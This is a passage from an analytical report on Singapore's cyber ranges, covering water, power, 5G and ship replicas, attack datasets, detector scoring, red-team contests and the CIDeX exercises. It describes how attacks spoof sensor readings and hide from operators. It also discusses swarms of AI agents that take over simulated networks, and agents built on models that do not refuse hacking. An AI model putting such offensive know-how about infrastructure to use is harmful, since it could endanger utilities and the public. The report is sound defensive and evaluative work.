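The newer replicas mix real and simulated parts differently. MariOT opened on 20 March 2025, after two years of planning and finding suppliers. iTrust developed it with Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority and several companies, including the local engineering group ST Engineering. It combines shipboard control equipment, which a university has room to install, with computer simulations, which presumably represent the hull, propeller and sea.

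In such a hybrid, an attack on the control equipment can be as realistic as in SWaT, because the intruder faces real devices and their flaws. The consequences, however, are only as realistic as the simulation. For example, if an intruder sends a false command to the steering gear, software would have to calculate where the ship goes. iTrust didn't specify in its announcement which of the ship's systems are physical.

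ClassNK, a Japanese organisation that sets and checks technical standards for ships, has certified that MariOT complies with its approach to cybersecurity. This certification does not measure how closely MariOT behaves like a ship, although iTrust calls it a "testament to the quality of the testbed".

Cyber5G, which followed in November 2025, replicates a 5G mobile network. MINDEF's *Factsheet on Cyber5G Testbed* (2025) lists the three main parts of a 5G network: the core, the edge and the radio access network. The core identifies subscribers and directs their traffic. The edge consists of servers close to users, for tasks that need a faster response than a distant data centre can give. The radio access network connects phones and other devices by radio.

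SUTD built the 5G replica with Nokia and two smaller companies, Terrabit Networks and CyberXCenter, from the same grade of equipment that telecoms operators use. Researchers can therefore observe real delays, data rates and handovers (when a moving phone switches from one antenna to the next), which a software model would have to imitate. MINDEF calls the replica "full-scale", which must mean that it has all the main parts of a 5G network, since a laboratory can't hold the thousands of antennas and millions of subscribers of a national one. An attack that exploits a flaw in the equipment should work much as it would on a national network, but one that depends on numbers, such as overloading the core with millions of phones, would need artificial traffic.

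The factsheet doesn't mention any link between Cyber5G and the water or power plants. A link would be useful because real utilities depend on telecoms companies for their remote sites, and WADI can already send data over an older type of mobile network.

### The digital twins

The cost of the physical plants is hard to estimate. iTrust's descriptions of SWaT, WADI and EPIC give no prices, but Kandasamy and colleagues cite a European Commission survey of smart-grid laboratories, most of which cost around 2 million euros to set up. Running the plants also costs money, and in 2019 iTrust obtained another S$17.2 million from the National Research Foundation for research and testbed operations, including a five-year grant for the operations. A plant's layout is also difficult to change once the steel pipes and copper cables are installed.

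SUTD's researchers therefore began making virtual copies in 2015, the year SWaT opened. That year, Antonioli and Tippenhauer introduced MiniCPS, a set of software tools they used to imitate SWaT's network on an ordinary computer. Each controller is a small program that has the same network address as the original and exchanges real EtherNet/IP messages with the others. The simulated physics is very basic. A valve is a single value, open or closed, and the water level is a whole number in a file. A separate program repeatedly checks whether the valve is open and adjusts the level.

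This was enough for their purpose of studying attacks on network traffic, but it wouldn't be enough to find out whether a pump overheats. They developed an attack in MiniCPS and then confirmed it on a real testbed. MiniCPS also has to run in real time because its programs use normal network software, so an experiment that takes six hours in SWaT can't be shortened to six minutes.

EPICTWIN, the digital twin of the power replica, models the physics much better. Kandasamy and colleagues built it in three layers. The bottom layer is a model of EPIC's generators, cables and loads in Simulink, a commercial simulation program, which calculates currents and voltages in real time. The top layer consists of about 20 virtual machines that emulate EPIC's controllers, protective devices and network switches. They use the same IEC 61850 messages as the physical plant, so their recorded network traffic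 looks similar to the plant's. The electricity meters are also software.

In EPIC, a sensor on a cable is wired directly to a protective device. The twin replaces that wire with a separate data channel, where the simulation publishes each measurement and the virtual device reads it. Each device therefore has two network connections, one to the simulated physics and one to the control network. An intruder on the control network can falsify what the controllers and operators see, but can change the simulated current only by making a device act, such as by opening a breaker. The same is true in the physical plant.

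Kandasamy and colleagues demonstrated the twin with an attack on a heat pump. When the owner sends a command to switch the pump off, a program on a virtual switch intercepts it and leaves the pump on, but reports that it is off. The owner's screen also shows the current, which could reveal the attack because a pump that is off shouldn't draw any, so the program replaces the current and voltage readings too. Kandasamy's team packaged this in a tool called EpicSploit, so that a researcher with no hacking experience can launch an attack and test a detector against it.

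The whole twin ran on two ordinary laptops. The original setup also used a special real-time computer for the physics, but Kandasamy and colleagues say a general-purpose machine would be enough. Their paper lists seven differences from EPIC. The effects in the last column are inferences from these differences.

| EPIC | EPICTWIN | Likely effect on a security test |
|---|---|---|
| Ring networks provide a second route if a link fails | No working rings | The twin can't show how the network copes with a cut cable |
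| Two network switches in each part of the grid | One virtual machine does the work of both | An intruder has fewer separate devices to attack |
| Meter readings pass through a small computer and a PLC on the way to SCADA | Readings go straight to SCADA | Attacks on the devices in between are impossible |
| Loads change by fixed amounts, such as 1, 2 or 5 kilowatts | Loads change in steps of 10% | Changes in demand don't match exactly |
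| SWaT and WADI draw varying amounts of power | The water plants are fixed loads | A power attack can't spread to the water plants |
| Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics | A simplified power source replaces them | Attacks on the power electronics are impossible |
| Signals have confidential names | Signals have different names | An attack script needs changes before it works on EPIC |

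The design creates two further limits. First, the virtual controllers run on Linux and general-purpose software, so they don't contain the flaws of the WAGO controllers in EPIC. Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that users who have a manufacturer's own software could install that instead. The second limit is timing. The twin's measurements travel over a type of data channel that, in earlier tests, had delays of up to 100 milliseconds for about 90% of devices and longer for the rest. Kandasamy and colleagues noticed no delays, which is good enough for an operator watching a screen. But EPIC's protective devices send each other warnings within four milliseconds, and a virtual device that receives fault data 100 milliseconds late will also react late.

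For the connected plants, the most serious limitation is that the simulation keeps the water load fixed. An intruder can black out the simulated smart home but can't stop a pump or make a reservoir run dry. The virtual copy of EPIC that Mashima and colleagues generated from files for NCL also models only the power plant.

iTrust may be closing this gap. In its 2025 newsletter, the centre's founding director, Aditya Mathur, wrote that its interconnected physical testbeds would "soon" have digital counterparts. iTrust now lists a facility called Cyber Twins, which it describes as a reconfigurable "system-of-systems". If this means that the twins of the water and power plants can exchange data as the physical plants exchange water and electricity, researchers could repeat a spreading attack many times without waiting six hours for the tanks to fill.

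## What have attacks on the replicas shown, and do the results hold for real plants?

iTrust's researchers have shown many times that someone who already controls part of a replica's network can overflow its tanks, run them dry and hide this from the operator. It is much harder to tell how often a defender would notice. The evidence comes mainly from recordings of attacks on SWaT and WADI, and from a yearly contest in which outside teams attack the replicas.

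### The recordings

Plant owners rarely share their data because they worry about safety and their customers' privacy, according to *Using datasets from industrial control systems for cyber security research and education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020). A recording from a real plant would also be hard to use, since nobody could be sure which odd readings came from an attack. Goh and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking SWaT themselves.

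The researchers ran the plant continuously from 22 December 2015 to 2 January 2016. They launched no attacks for the first seven days, then 36 over the last four. The plant's data historian recorded the values of all 51 sensors and actuators every second, producing 946,722 rows. Twenty-six of the attacks interfered with a single sensor or actuator, four hit several devices in one stage of the plant, and six spread over more than one stage. The researchers assumed that the intruder had already reached the network between the controllers and the SCADA workstation, so they altered messages there without having to break in.

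The team logged when each attack started and ended, then labelled every row between those times as "attack" and all the others as normal.

The WADI recording covers 123 sensors and actuators over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks, according to iTrust. Newer recordings include one from December 2019, when iTrust infected SWaT's engineering workstation with malware that stole data and disrupted the treatment process, and one from December 2023, when it ran the two water plants together for 100 hours without any attacks. iTrust's *Summary of available datasets* also lists two SWaT recordings from early 2026. Most researchers still use the 2015 SWaT recording, according to *DKD-KAN* (2026).

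By August 2019, iTrust had received 450 requests for its data from 52 countries. Universities and research institutes made 88% of the requests. The SWaT data was the most popular, with 412 downloads. By about the end of 2020, iTrust counted 1,029 requests from 66 countries.

### How to score a detector

A typical detector learns how the plant behaves from the normal days, then looks for anything unusual in the attack days. Lin and colleagues tested TABOR, a detector that is easier to understand than most. It learns each tank's cycle, in which the water rises, stays level for a while, falls, and rises again. It also learns which events go together. For instance, the first tank can't empty quickly if the inlet valve is closed and the outlet pump is off. TABOR raises an alarm if a tank skips a step in its cycle or if two events occur together for the first time. It did better than two earlier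 detectors on the same recording, a comparison that was possible only because everyone could get the same data.

Researchers usually score detectors row by row, with two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged rows that really belong to an attack. Recall is the share of attack rows that the detector flags. Suppose that a recording has 1,000 rows and 120 of them belong to attacks, which is close to the 12% share that *DKD-KAN* gives for SWaT's attack file. If a detector flags 100 rows and is right about 80 of them, then:

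precision = 80 / 100 = 80%

recall = 80 / 120 = 67%

Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a detector that never raises an alarm would still label 880 of the 1,000 rows correctly.

### What is wrong with the data and the scores

Sources differ even on the number of attacks in the SWaT recording. Goh and colleagues give 36, while iTrust's dataset page gives 41, possibly because five attacks had no effect on the physical readings. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) counts 35 events, because two attacks followed each other without a gap. It also found one attack whose start and end times didn't match anything on iTrust's list. The figure of four days for the attack period is also inexact. SWaT's attack file has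 449,919 rows, which at one row a second is a little over five days.

The length of the attacks is a bigger problem than these small errors. Goh and colleagues wrote that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, one lasted 598 minutes and all the others less than 30. At one row a second, the long attack fills 35,880 of the file's 54,621 attack rows. A detector that flagged this whole attack but missed all the others would therefore have a recall of 66%, about the same as the detector in the example above.

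Some researchers also use a more lenient rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags even one row during an attack, they count every row of that attack as detected. The rule is reasonable in that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating, but it can give a useless detector a high score. A detector that ignores the plant and flags 1% of all rows at random would raise about six alarms during a ten-minute attack, so it would almost always be credited with the whole attack, and its recall would be close to 100%. It would also flag about 3,950 of the 395,298 normal rows, so its precision would be 54,621 / (54,621 + 3,950), or 93%, and its F1 score about 0.96. Without point adjustment, the F1 score of the same alarms would be 0.02. A high score on SWaT therefore means very little unless the paper explains which counting rule it used.

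The labels also don't account for the time the plant takes to recover after an attack stops. SWaT's first tank needed nearly two hours to settle after the 12-minute attack, but the file labels that period as normal, so a detector that correctly flags a problem with the tank is scored as raising many false alarms.

The plant's normal behaviour may also drift between the days used for training and the days used for testing. A detector can't tell a harmless change from an attack if its training data included neither. SWaT's training data are vulnerable to this because they begin with an empty plant that took hours to fill. Also, 14 of the 51 channels, all from pumps, never change during training but may change during the test, so any change in them looks suspicious, whatever the cause. A detector can therefore get credit for detecting an attack when it has only registered that a backup pump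 came on.

Kaspersky, a security company, says its detector also found seven anomalies in the SWaT data that were unrelated to the attacks and that iTrust hadn't known about. By Kaspersky's count, the detector caught 23 of 34 attacks, and nine of the 11 it missed had little effect. These are a vendor's claims about its own product.

iTrust has fixed some of the errors. In 2018 it released a version of SWaT's normal data without the first half hour, when staff had been draining a tank. In 2019 it removed periods from the WADI data in which the plant had been unstable, added labels and corrected the dates of the attacks. Scores on the old and new WADI files are therefore not comparable. More corrections may be slow to come, because since July 2022 iTrust has provided the data "as is" and no longer answers questions about them, according to iTrust's *Datasets*.

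A better scoring rule would also help. Lin and colleagues describe one from BATADAL, a competition for attack detectors on a simulated town water network. Half of the score depends on how quickly the detector detects each attack. Taking six minutes to detect a 30-minute attack earns 0.8, and every attack counts equally, however long it is. The other half is the average of the share of attack rows that the detector flags and the share of normal rows that it leaves unflagged. This rule solves the problem of the 598-minute attack, but a detector that always raises an alarm gets full marks for speed and half marks for the rest, for a total of 0.75. Lin and colleagues scored 51 student groups this way, and the best reached 0.924.

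### The yearly contest

The recordings contain only attacks that iTrust's own staff thought of. To collect others, iTrust has invited outside red teams to attack the replicas every year since 2016 except 2018. The contest is now called the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS). The armed forces' DIS organises it with iTrust, and CSA sponsors it.

The figures for the early years come from *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017), the *SUTD Security Showdown (S3-17) Event Report* by Furtado, Goh and colleagues (2017), and *Detecting Cyber-Threats in a Simulated Water Treatment Facility* by the security company Radiflow. The later figures come from iTrust's newsletters and contest pages, including *CISS 2023*, *CISS 2024* (2024) and *CISS 2026* (2026).

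| Year | Red teams | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | An online round, then three hours each on SWaT |
| 2017 | 5 | Two days on SWaT |
| 2019 | 7 | Four days on SWaT, with five blue teams |
| 2020 | 17 | Online, with about four hours each on SWaT |
| 2023 | 10 finalists | A 48-hour qualifying round, then finals |
| 2024 | 56 signed up | A single 48-hour round with recordings, digital twins and physical replicas |
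| 2025 | 53 | A 48-hour qualifying round, then four hours each for ten finalists |
| 2026 | 70 signed up by 8 July | A 48-hour qualifying round, then four-hour finals |

The 2020 contest has the most detailed statistics. According to iTrust (2020), 84 attackers from seven countries launched 82 attacks and then 2,657 "updated" ones, presumably new versions of attacks already under way. Although the teams had received full details of how the plant works, only 2.3% of the attacks were on the physical process. The rest were on SWaT's computers and network. Most of these probably left no trace in the water levels and flow rates, so the kind of detector researchers test on the 2015 recording would have missed them.

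Ten defence teams took part that year, and their detectors produced 77,180 alerts in 88 hours, or 877 an hour. Before the first attack, they produced 51 alarms an hour. If that figure covers all ten teams, each detector averaged about five alarms an hour while nothing was happening, or at most while a red team was looking around, and at that rate an operator would soon stop reading them.

iTrust's summary doesn't reveal how many of the 2020 attacks succeeded or how many the detectors noticed. Researchers can work out the first number, because the dataset that iTrust released afterwards records the target, the intent and the success or failure of each attack, according to iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)*.

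In 2024 iTrust used a more careful method to test commercial detectors. *Briefing to IDS Teams* (2024) set aside six days for the detectors to learn the plants' normal behaviour and two for the test, with attacks only on the physical processes. Each detector could earn up to four points for each of five things: identifying the device under attack, writing alerts that people can understand, accuracy, speed, and not disturbing the plant. Full marks for speed required a reaction within five seconds. The accuracy scale has a gap, since 70% earns three points and 49% earns two, but 60% isn't covered. The briefing explains the method but doesn't report how well the products performed.

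The rules for attackers were stricter in the 2025 finals. iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) describes how each team received recorded network traffic and plant data weeks in advance, followed by a list of objectives. The team then had three hours to explore the networks without attacking anything. In the final, it had one hour with the power replica, then three hours with the power and water replicas together. Before each attack, the team had to tell a judge its goal and method and wait for permission. Each objective was worth up to 400 points, depending on its difficulty. Teams earned extra credit for new ideas and for stealth, which the judges measured by the alerts from a simple detector and the amount of traffic the team generated.

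Munich University of Applied Sciences won the 2025 contest, ahead of a joint team from two German security companies and a team from Stanford. All three were taking part for the first time, as were nearly 80% of the teams that year, according to iTrust (2026). The 2024 winners were NUS students with "limited experience in OT", according to NUS Computing's *NUS Greyhats’ Team Sesame Wins First Place at CISS 2024*. Good general hackers seem able to learn enough about industrial systems to win, at least if somebody gives them the documents. iTrust's account of the 2025 contest ranks the teams without listing the objectives they achieved, so it doesn't show whether the winners managed an attack such as flooding a tank, or achieved little but still more than the other teams.

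In the 2026 scenario, the red team breaks into a port's 5G network, shuts down the power replica and then takes control of a pirate ship, which MariOT represents. This is the closest thing yet to an attack across several essential services, although iTrust doesn't specify in its description whether the 5G and ship replicas are really connected to the power replica or only in the story. The finals were due in mid-September, but in late November iTrust's contest page still listed the prizes and no winners.

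### AI on the replicas

Most of the AI research on these plants is about detecting attacks, and much of it uses the 2015 recording. iTrust also held a competition for AI-based defences in 2024. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) instead looks for attacks that defenders may have overlooked, using SWaT as its example.

No published experiment seems to have had a language model plan or carry out an attack on SWaT, WADI or their twins. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) cites a related study by Cook and colleagues on using language models to put together attacks on industrial control systems. The paper itself examines controller code written by language models that combines one manufacturer's equipment with the wrong protocol. A mistake like that would matter on the replicas because the water plants and the power plant use different makes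 of controller and mostly different protocols.

The nearest thing in practice to a test of AI hacking was the 2025 edition of the national defence exercise CIDeX, for which iTrust supplied water, power and ship systems. An AI tool suggested attack routes, and human planners developed them into scenarios. Some CISS finalists may also have used language models that year, because their computers had internet access and they could install their own tools. The published ranking doesn't show which teams did.

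### Would it work on a real plant?

The basic mechanism should carry over to real plants, since a controller in a city waterworks will also act on a false water level. The numbers are much less reliable. The contest does not show that a good team needs four hours to damage a waterworks, and the recordings do not show that a detector would catch two thirds of all attacks.

One reason is that attackers on the replicas get so much help. Marina Krotofil, a specialist in industrial security, briefed the 2025 CISS finalists on how such an attack normally unfolds. The intruder has to get access, discover how the plant works, learn to control it, cause the damage and hide the evidence, often going back a step when something fails. Industrial systems are often unique and ordinary hacking tools reveal little about the equipment, so discovery takes up most of the operation. The organisers gave the finalists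 access and much of the information they would otherwise have had to discover, through network diagrams, recordings and a three-hour tour. Krotofil also referred them to published papers about SWaT. The same papers are probably in language models' training data, so a model's success on SWaT could partly come from memory.

The contest therefore resembles an attack by an insider, and iTrust described it that way in 2020. The results are closer to an upper limit on what an outsider could do in the same time. But a real intruder, unlike the contestants, could spend months inside a network and would not have to ask a judge for permission.

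The replicas also can't show much about real damage, because iTrust has to reuse its pumps and the judges are there partly to keep the plant safe. In one recorded attack, Goh and colleagues set the reported level of the stage 3 tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The controller kept pumping water out while the true level fell below the "low" mark. The researchers write that this could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps "given sufficient time", but they stopped before that happened. The damage is therefore only predicted, and whether it would occur depends on protective hardware, such as a mechanical cut-off, that differs from plant to plant.

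No one defends the replicas during these attacks, either. The blue teams in the contest had to watch without interfering, and the 598-minute attack in the recording continued that long because the people running the plant were also the attackers. At a real waterworks, an operator would have had almost ten hours to inspect a tank.

However, he might not have done so. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the results of simulated attacks on two American organisations, one of them in the water sector. Its red teams gained full control of the computer domain at both, and only one organisation detected them, according to SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities*. One security centre stopped an intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but mostly let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team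 Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Although these accounts are mainly about office and cloud systems, they suggest that the lack of operators on the replicas exaggerates the danger to well-run plants but makes little difference for badly run ones.

A city's water distribution network is larger than WADI, so an intruder has more places to get in but also more to understand once inside.

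For detectors, the biggest difference is that attacks on real plants are rare. The detector in the earlier example mistakenly flagged 20 of 880 normal rows, or 2.3%. If a real plant were under attack for one hour in a year, a detector with the same error rates would catch 40 minutes of the attack and raise false alarms for about 200 hours. Its precision would fall from 80% to about 0.3%. The 2024 contest allowed full marks with a false alarm rate of up to 10%.

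A detector trained on SWaT's tanks must also be retrained before it is of use at another plant, but retraining needs only normal data, which every plant produces. iTrust and the Singaporean company Ensign InfoSecurity have a grant to turn iTrust's detectors into a product for operators of essential services. iTrust has also built a digital twin of the first two stages of a water plant in Gwinnett County, in the US state of Georgia, and one of its researchers demonstrated work on it there in October 2025. If the twin behaves like the American plant, researchers could repeat SWaT's attacks on it and compare the results, which would be a far more direct test than another score on the 2015 recording.

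## How do the armed forces and critical sectors use the ranges?

The armed forces and critical sectors use the ranges mainly to train defenders, who play almost no part in iTrust's recordings and contest. The Singapore Armed Forces train on their own range, CyTEC. Their Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS) has also run the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) every November since 2022. In CIDeX, staff from power companies, telecoms operators and other essential services defend simulated networks and physical replicas.

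### CyTEC and the digital range

Civilians who take part in CIDeX have usually attended a course first at CyTEC, which is in Stagmont Camp.

The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) has wanted a bigger range for years. In July 2022 the defence publisher Janes reported that the ministry would set up a "Centre of Excellence for Cyber Range" (Majumdar, 2022). Seven months later the ministry planned to turn CyTEC into a digital range, which may be the same project under a new name. MINDEF said the digital range would train the armed forces and host exercises with foreign militaries, companies and universities. The Straits Times reported that the first phase will "initially" use the existing CyTEC building, so a new building may follow.

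The upgraded CyTEC should be able to simulate networks that closely resemble Singapore's real ones, with AI helping to do this on a large scale. MINDEF didn't specify which part of the work the AI does. The work includes setting up the machines and user accounts of every simulated company, generating its everyday traffic and preparing the attacks. Overseas partners will be able to connect remotely for joint exercises. MINDEF's *Singapore’s Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) describes one that Singapore already hosted in February 2026 for over 2,500 people from 29 nations, many of whom took part from abroad.

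CyTEC also experiments with AI agents for digital forensics, the work of reconstructing an intrusion from the traces it leaves. The agents look for anomalies and take over repetitive steps, so human analysts have more time to search for intruders. MINDEF gave no error rates for the agents. These would be useful, because an analyst who relies on an agent to read the logs may never see an entry it missed.

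It is unclear whether the first phase has opened. MINDEF promised it for 2026 without naming a month, and no announcement of an opening had appeared by early December. The AI agents at CIDeX in November may have run on the new range, but this is a guess based on the ministry calling the AI tool it used in the 2025 exercise "an early slice" of the range's capability.

### The training command

On 6 November 2026, DIS inaugurated a Training Command, which would be the natural body to run courses on the range. It will train people in six fields, including cybersecurity, intelligence and electronic protection, according to AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026). Neither that article nor Lianhe Zaobao's *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报* mentions the digital range, so any link between the command and the range is an inference.

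The command has three main units, of which the Cyber Defence School is the most likely user of the range. The other two are an intelligence institute that trains analysts and an advanced school that works with universities and companies to keep experienced personnel up to date. Lianhe Zaobao reported that DIS had planned to set up the command in 2023, but gave priority to its operational commands and relied on the army's training schools.

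For now the command is largely a reorganisation. Two of the intelligence institute's four schools already existed, and the other two are due to start work in April 2027. One of the new schools will teach soldiers to process large amounts of data with AI models. Another school, for digital skills and engineering, should follow within a few years and offer more AI courses. It is therefore too early to expect the command to have affected how well Singapore's cyber defenders perform.

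### CIDeX from 2022 to 2025

The first CIDeX lasted two days and used one office network and three replicas. MINDEF's *National Agencies Tackle Cyber Threats at Inaugural Cyber Defence Exercise* (2022) describes attackers who tried to poison the water treatment plant, stop water distribution and cut off the power. Of the more than 100 participants, 55 were defenders, according to MINDEF's *Digital and Intelligence Service takes part in first cyber defence exercise*. The others presumably played the attackers or helped to organise and support the exercise. If so, the exercise needed almost one other person for each defender, which is a good reason to automate some of the attacking.

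A year later the number of participants had doubled. MINDEF's *Senior Ministers of State Visit Cyber Defence Exercise* (2023) lists new replicas of a gas pipeline, a 5G network and an airport, and attacks that included overloading the airport's substation. *National cyber defence exercise ramps up scale & complexity* (Tham, 2023) reports that the organisers set the events in a fictional nation. Nato's Cyber Coalition also used an imaginary country before it switched to copies of real ones in 2026, according to The Irish Times. A more faithful copy gives defenders better practice but would also be a useful guide for a real intruder. The upgraded CyTEC will have this problem if its simulations resemble Singapore's networks as closely as MINDEF intends.

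In 2024 the organisers added replicas of a rail system and a cloud network, according to MINDEF's *Over 200 Participants Tackle Cyber Threats at Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2024* (2024). MINDEF's count of replicas rose by only one, from six to seven, probably because it had begun to count the two water plants as one.

All 11 of the country's critical sectors took part for the first time in 2025, according to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025). The 2025 participant list includes banks, a hospital group and media companies, none of which were on the 2024 list.

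| Year | Participants | Organisations, with DIS and CSA | Replicas | Attacks MINDEF described | Course beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 100 | 17 | Water treatment, water distribution, power | Poisoned water, no water distribution, power cut | 3 days |
| 2023 | Over 200 | 26 | The same, plus gas pipeline, 5G and airport | Overloaded airport substation, attack on water distribution, gas plant shutdown | 5 days |
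| 2024 | Over 200 | 28 | The same, plus rail and cloud | Compromised 5G network, disrupted power and rail | 6 days |
| 2025 | Over 250 | 35 | 5G, power, rail, water and ship systems, possibly others | Compromised 5G network, disrupted power and rail | 6 days |

The replicas have not expanded to cover every sector. None that MINDEF has named reproduces a hospital or a bank. This may not matter much for banks, whose services run mostly on ordinary computers and would look similar on a virtual office network. But hospitals also have scanners, infusion pumps and other medical devices, which staff can't practise protecting on a replica of a railway.

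The exercise is also small relative to the organisations it serves. In 2025 it averaged a little over seven people per organisation, including the attackers, while a large bank or telecoms operator has a much bigger security staff. Any wider benefit depends on whether participants teach their colleagues what they learned.

### What happens during a run

MINDEF's accounts of these four exercises don't explain how the systems were connected. Most participants work at a single site, which was the National University of Singapore in the first two years, then a training institute, and then the Singapore Institute of Technology. SUTD's water and power plants are too large to move there, so the defenders probably reach them over a network, as trainees at CyTEC already do. NCL also supports the exercise, and its machines would be well suited to hosting the virtual office networks. In 2024 each of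 the seven office networks had a corresponding replica, so an attack could start in an office and end at a pump or a railway signal.

In an attack on a water company, the attackers might send a fraudulent e-mail to a fictional employee and take over his computer. They then look for a machine that connects to both the office and the plant, such as an engineer's workstation, and use it to send a false command to a PLC. Meanwhile, the company's defenders search the logs and network traffic for anything unusual. If they find the intruder in time, they can lock the stolen account or cut the connection between office and plant. Cutting the connection is safer, but managers may then be unable to see what the plant is doing.

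In 2022 the attackers came from DIS and CSA. Later they also came from the Defence Science and Technology Agency, the government's technology agency (GovTech), and the authorities for telecoms and land transport. An engineer from the transport authority should know better than most hackers which fault would stop a train.

MINDEF said in 2025 that the exercise's "planning and control team" carried out the attacks. If the same people write the scenario and carry it out, they can slow down when the defenders are lost and press harder when the defenders are bored. This is good for teaching but makes the outcome hard to interpret, because a team that keeps its power grid running may have defended it well or may have faced lenient attackers.

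That year the planners also used intelligence from real cyber operations, according to SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training* (2025). The telecoms operator Singtel and technology companies such as Google Cloud, Fortinet and Dragos commented on the scenarios and taught parts of the six-day course. Some of these companies sell the kind of tool the defenders were learning to use, so they also had a commercial interest in the course.

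### AI as target, planner and attacker

AI first appeared in CIDeX in 2024, when the new cloud network included working AI models for participants to defend. They learned how an intruder might exploit the models' weaknesses. *CYBER DEFENDERS TAKE ON NEW THREATS IN CLOUD AND AI*, in the armed forces' magazine Pioneer, refers to "AI-driven threats", which suggests that AI carried out the attacks. MINDEF more specifically described the models as systems with vulnerabilities, so CNA was probably right to report that AI threats featured for the first time in 2026.

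The AI tool that suggested attack routes in 2025 came from CyTEC. Each route, or attack path, is a sequence of steps an intruder takes from a first foothold to a goal. One path might lead from an office computer to a password server, then to an engineer's workstation, and finally to the controller of a circuit breaker.

Even a small network has many such paths. With 20 office computers, four servers and three workstations, an intruder who passes through one of each has 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 possible routes. Software can list them in moments, but most will be near-duplicates and many will fail because a password or a connection is missing. Human planners still have to choose the routes that would be useful for training the defenders. MINDEF didn't say whether the tool was a language model or how many of its suggestions the planners used. The tool only suggested paths, and it may not have been able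 to follow them itself.

A year later came the hundreds of AI agents that Kong reported on, which could take over a network themselves. The defenders had AI tools of their own to help them prepare. CNA's written summary of the broadcast leaves most of the important questions open:

| Question | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Nothing | The models, their makers and any changes to them |
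| How many agents? | "Hundreds" | Whether they worked together or separately, and how many ran at once |
| How autonomous were they? | They could take control of a network | Whether people chose the targets, gave hints or stepped in |
| How often did they succeed? | A takeover could happen "within hours" | The number of attempts and successes, and whether anyone was defending |
| What did they attack? | A simulated computer network | Whether they could reach the physical replicas |
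| What were the safeguards? | Nothing | How the organisers isolated, monitored and stopped the agents |

MINDEF published accounts of the first four exercises while they were going on. No similar account of the 2026 exercise had surfaced by early December, so the number of participants and the list of replicas for that year are missing here. The ministry may have disclosed more than CNA's summary contains.

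The claim about the takeover is weaker than it sounds. "Capable of" taking control may mean that the agents did so in the exercise, or only in a rehearsal on a network that nobody was defending. The number of agents also matters. Suppose that each agent has only a 1% chance of taking over the network in a given day, and that their chances are independent. With 300 agents, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

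1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

A swarm can therefore succeed almost every time even if each agent in it usually fails. Its real success rate would probably be lower than 95%, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Anyone assessing how dangerous a particular model is needs to know whether one strong agent or 300 weak ones broke in, though the difference matters little to the defenders.

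The choice of model matters too, because AI companies train many of their models to refuse hacking requests. The organisers could have used an openly available model, obtained special access from a company, or built their own agents around a commercial model that did not refuse. Foreign governments would learn something different about the threat from each choice. Military organisers can disclose which model they used. For example, Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reported that an exercise in Estonia the same month used OpenAI Daybreak.

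The missing information about safeguards is harder to excuse. Agents that can take over a simulated network could damage outside systems through a forgotten connection. They could also have damaged real pumps if they were able to reach SUTD's plants. The organisers may well have dealt with both risks, for example by running the agents on virtual machines with no route to the internet or the plants. Describing such precautions in general terms would reveal little.

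### Did the attack on the telecoms operators change the exercises?

The hacking group UNC3886's attack on Singapore's telecoms operators became public in July 2025 and changed the country's wider defences. Gwenda Fong, who became CSA's chief executive that month, said in the Straits Times' *Singapore shifts cyber strategy after UNC3886 attacks, deploys AI security tools* (2026) that defenders now have to assume a well-funded attacker is already inside their network, and search for him. He still has to move around to find what he wants, and his unusual traffic may give him away.

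CSA has begun scanning the internet-facing systems of essential services for weak points. GovTech uses an AI tool to run simulated attacks on about 2,000 government systems and another to check the source code of government software. In September, GovTech and CSA were still evaluating whether to extend the tools to other critical sectors.

It is much less certain that the attack changed CIDeX. The exercise already had a 5G replica in 2023, and the 2024 scenario included a compromised 5G network, so the organisers were worried about telecoms well before July 2025. The 2025 exercise took place four months after the first disclosure and used real intelligence. That intelligence may have included investigators' findings about UNC3886, but MINDEF and SUTD didn't make that connection when describing the exercise.

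There is a stronger case that the attack prompted the armed forces' decision to deploy sectoral cyber defence teams, which was planned to start in June 2026. The teams combine regular soldiers with reservists who have relevant civilian jobs. One member of the telecoms team, for instance, analyses cyber threats for the telecoms regulator. The teams are meant to help each critical sector continuously, whereas the armed forces previously helped only occasionally. But according to The Straits Times, when a journalist asked whether the attack had prompted the decision, the responsible commander, Benjamin Lim, said only that the teams would make the defence more persistent and proactive.

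Fong's lesson would be difficult to teach in a four-day exercise. Attackers at CIDeX have to break in, move through the network and cause a visible disruption before the exercise ends. A spy may stay hidden for months and avoid disrupting anything. To practise finding one, defenders would need several weeks of recorded logs with only a few traces of an intruder and no alarm to show where to start. Some logs should contain no intruder activity, so that defenders also learn when to stop looking. The 2026 exercise, with hundreds of agents that needed only hours, seems to have trained people for the opposite problem of having plenty of evidence but too little time to react.

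### Do the exercises improve defence?

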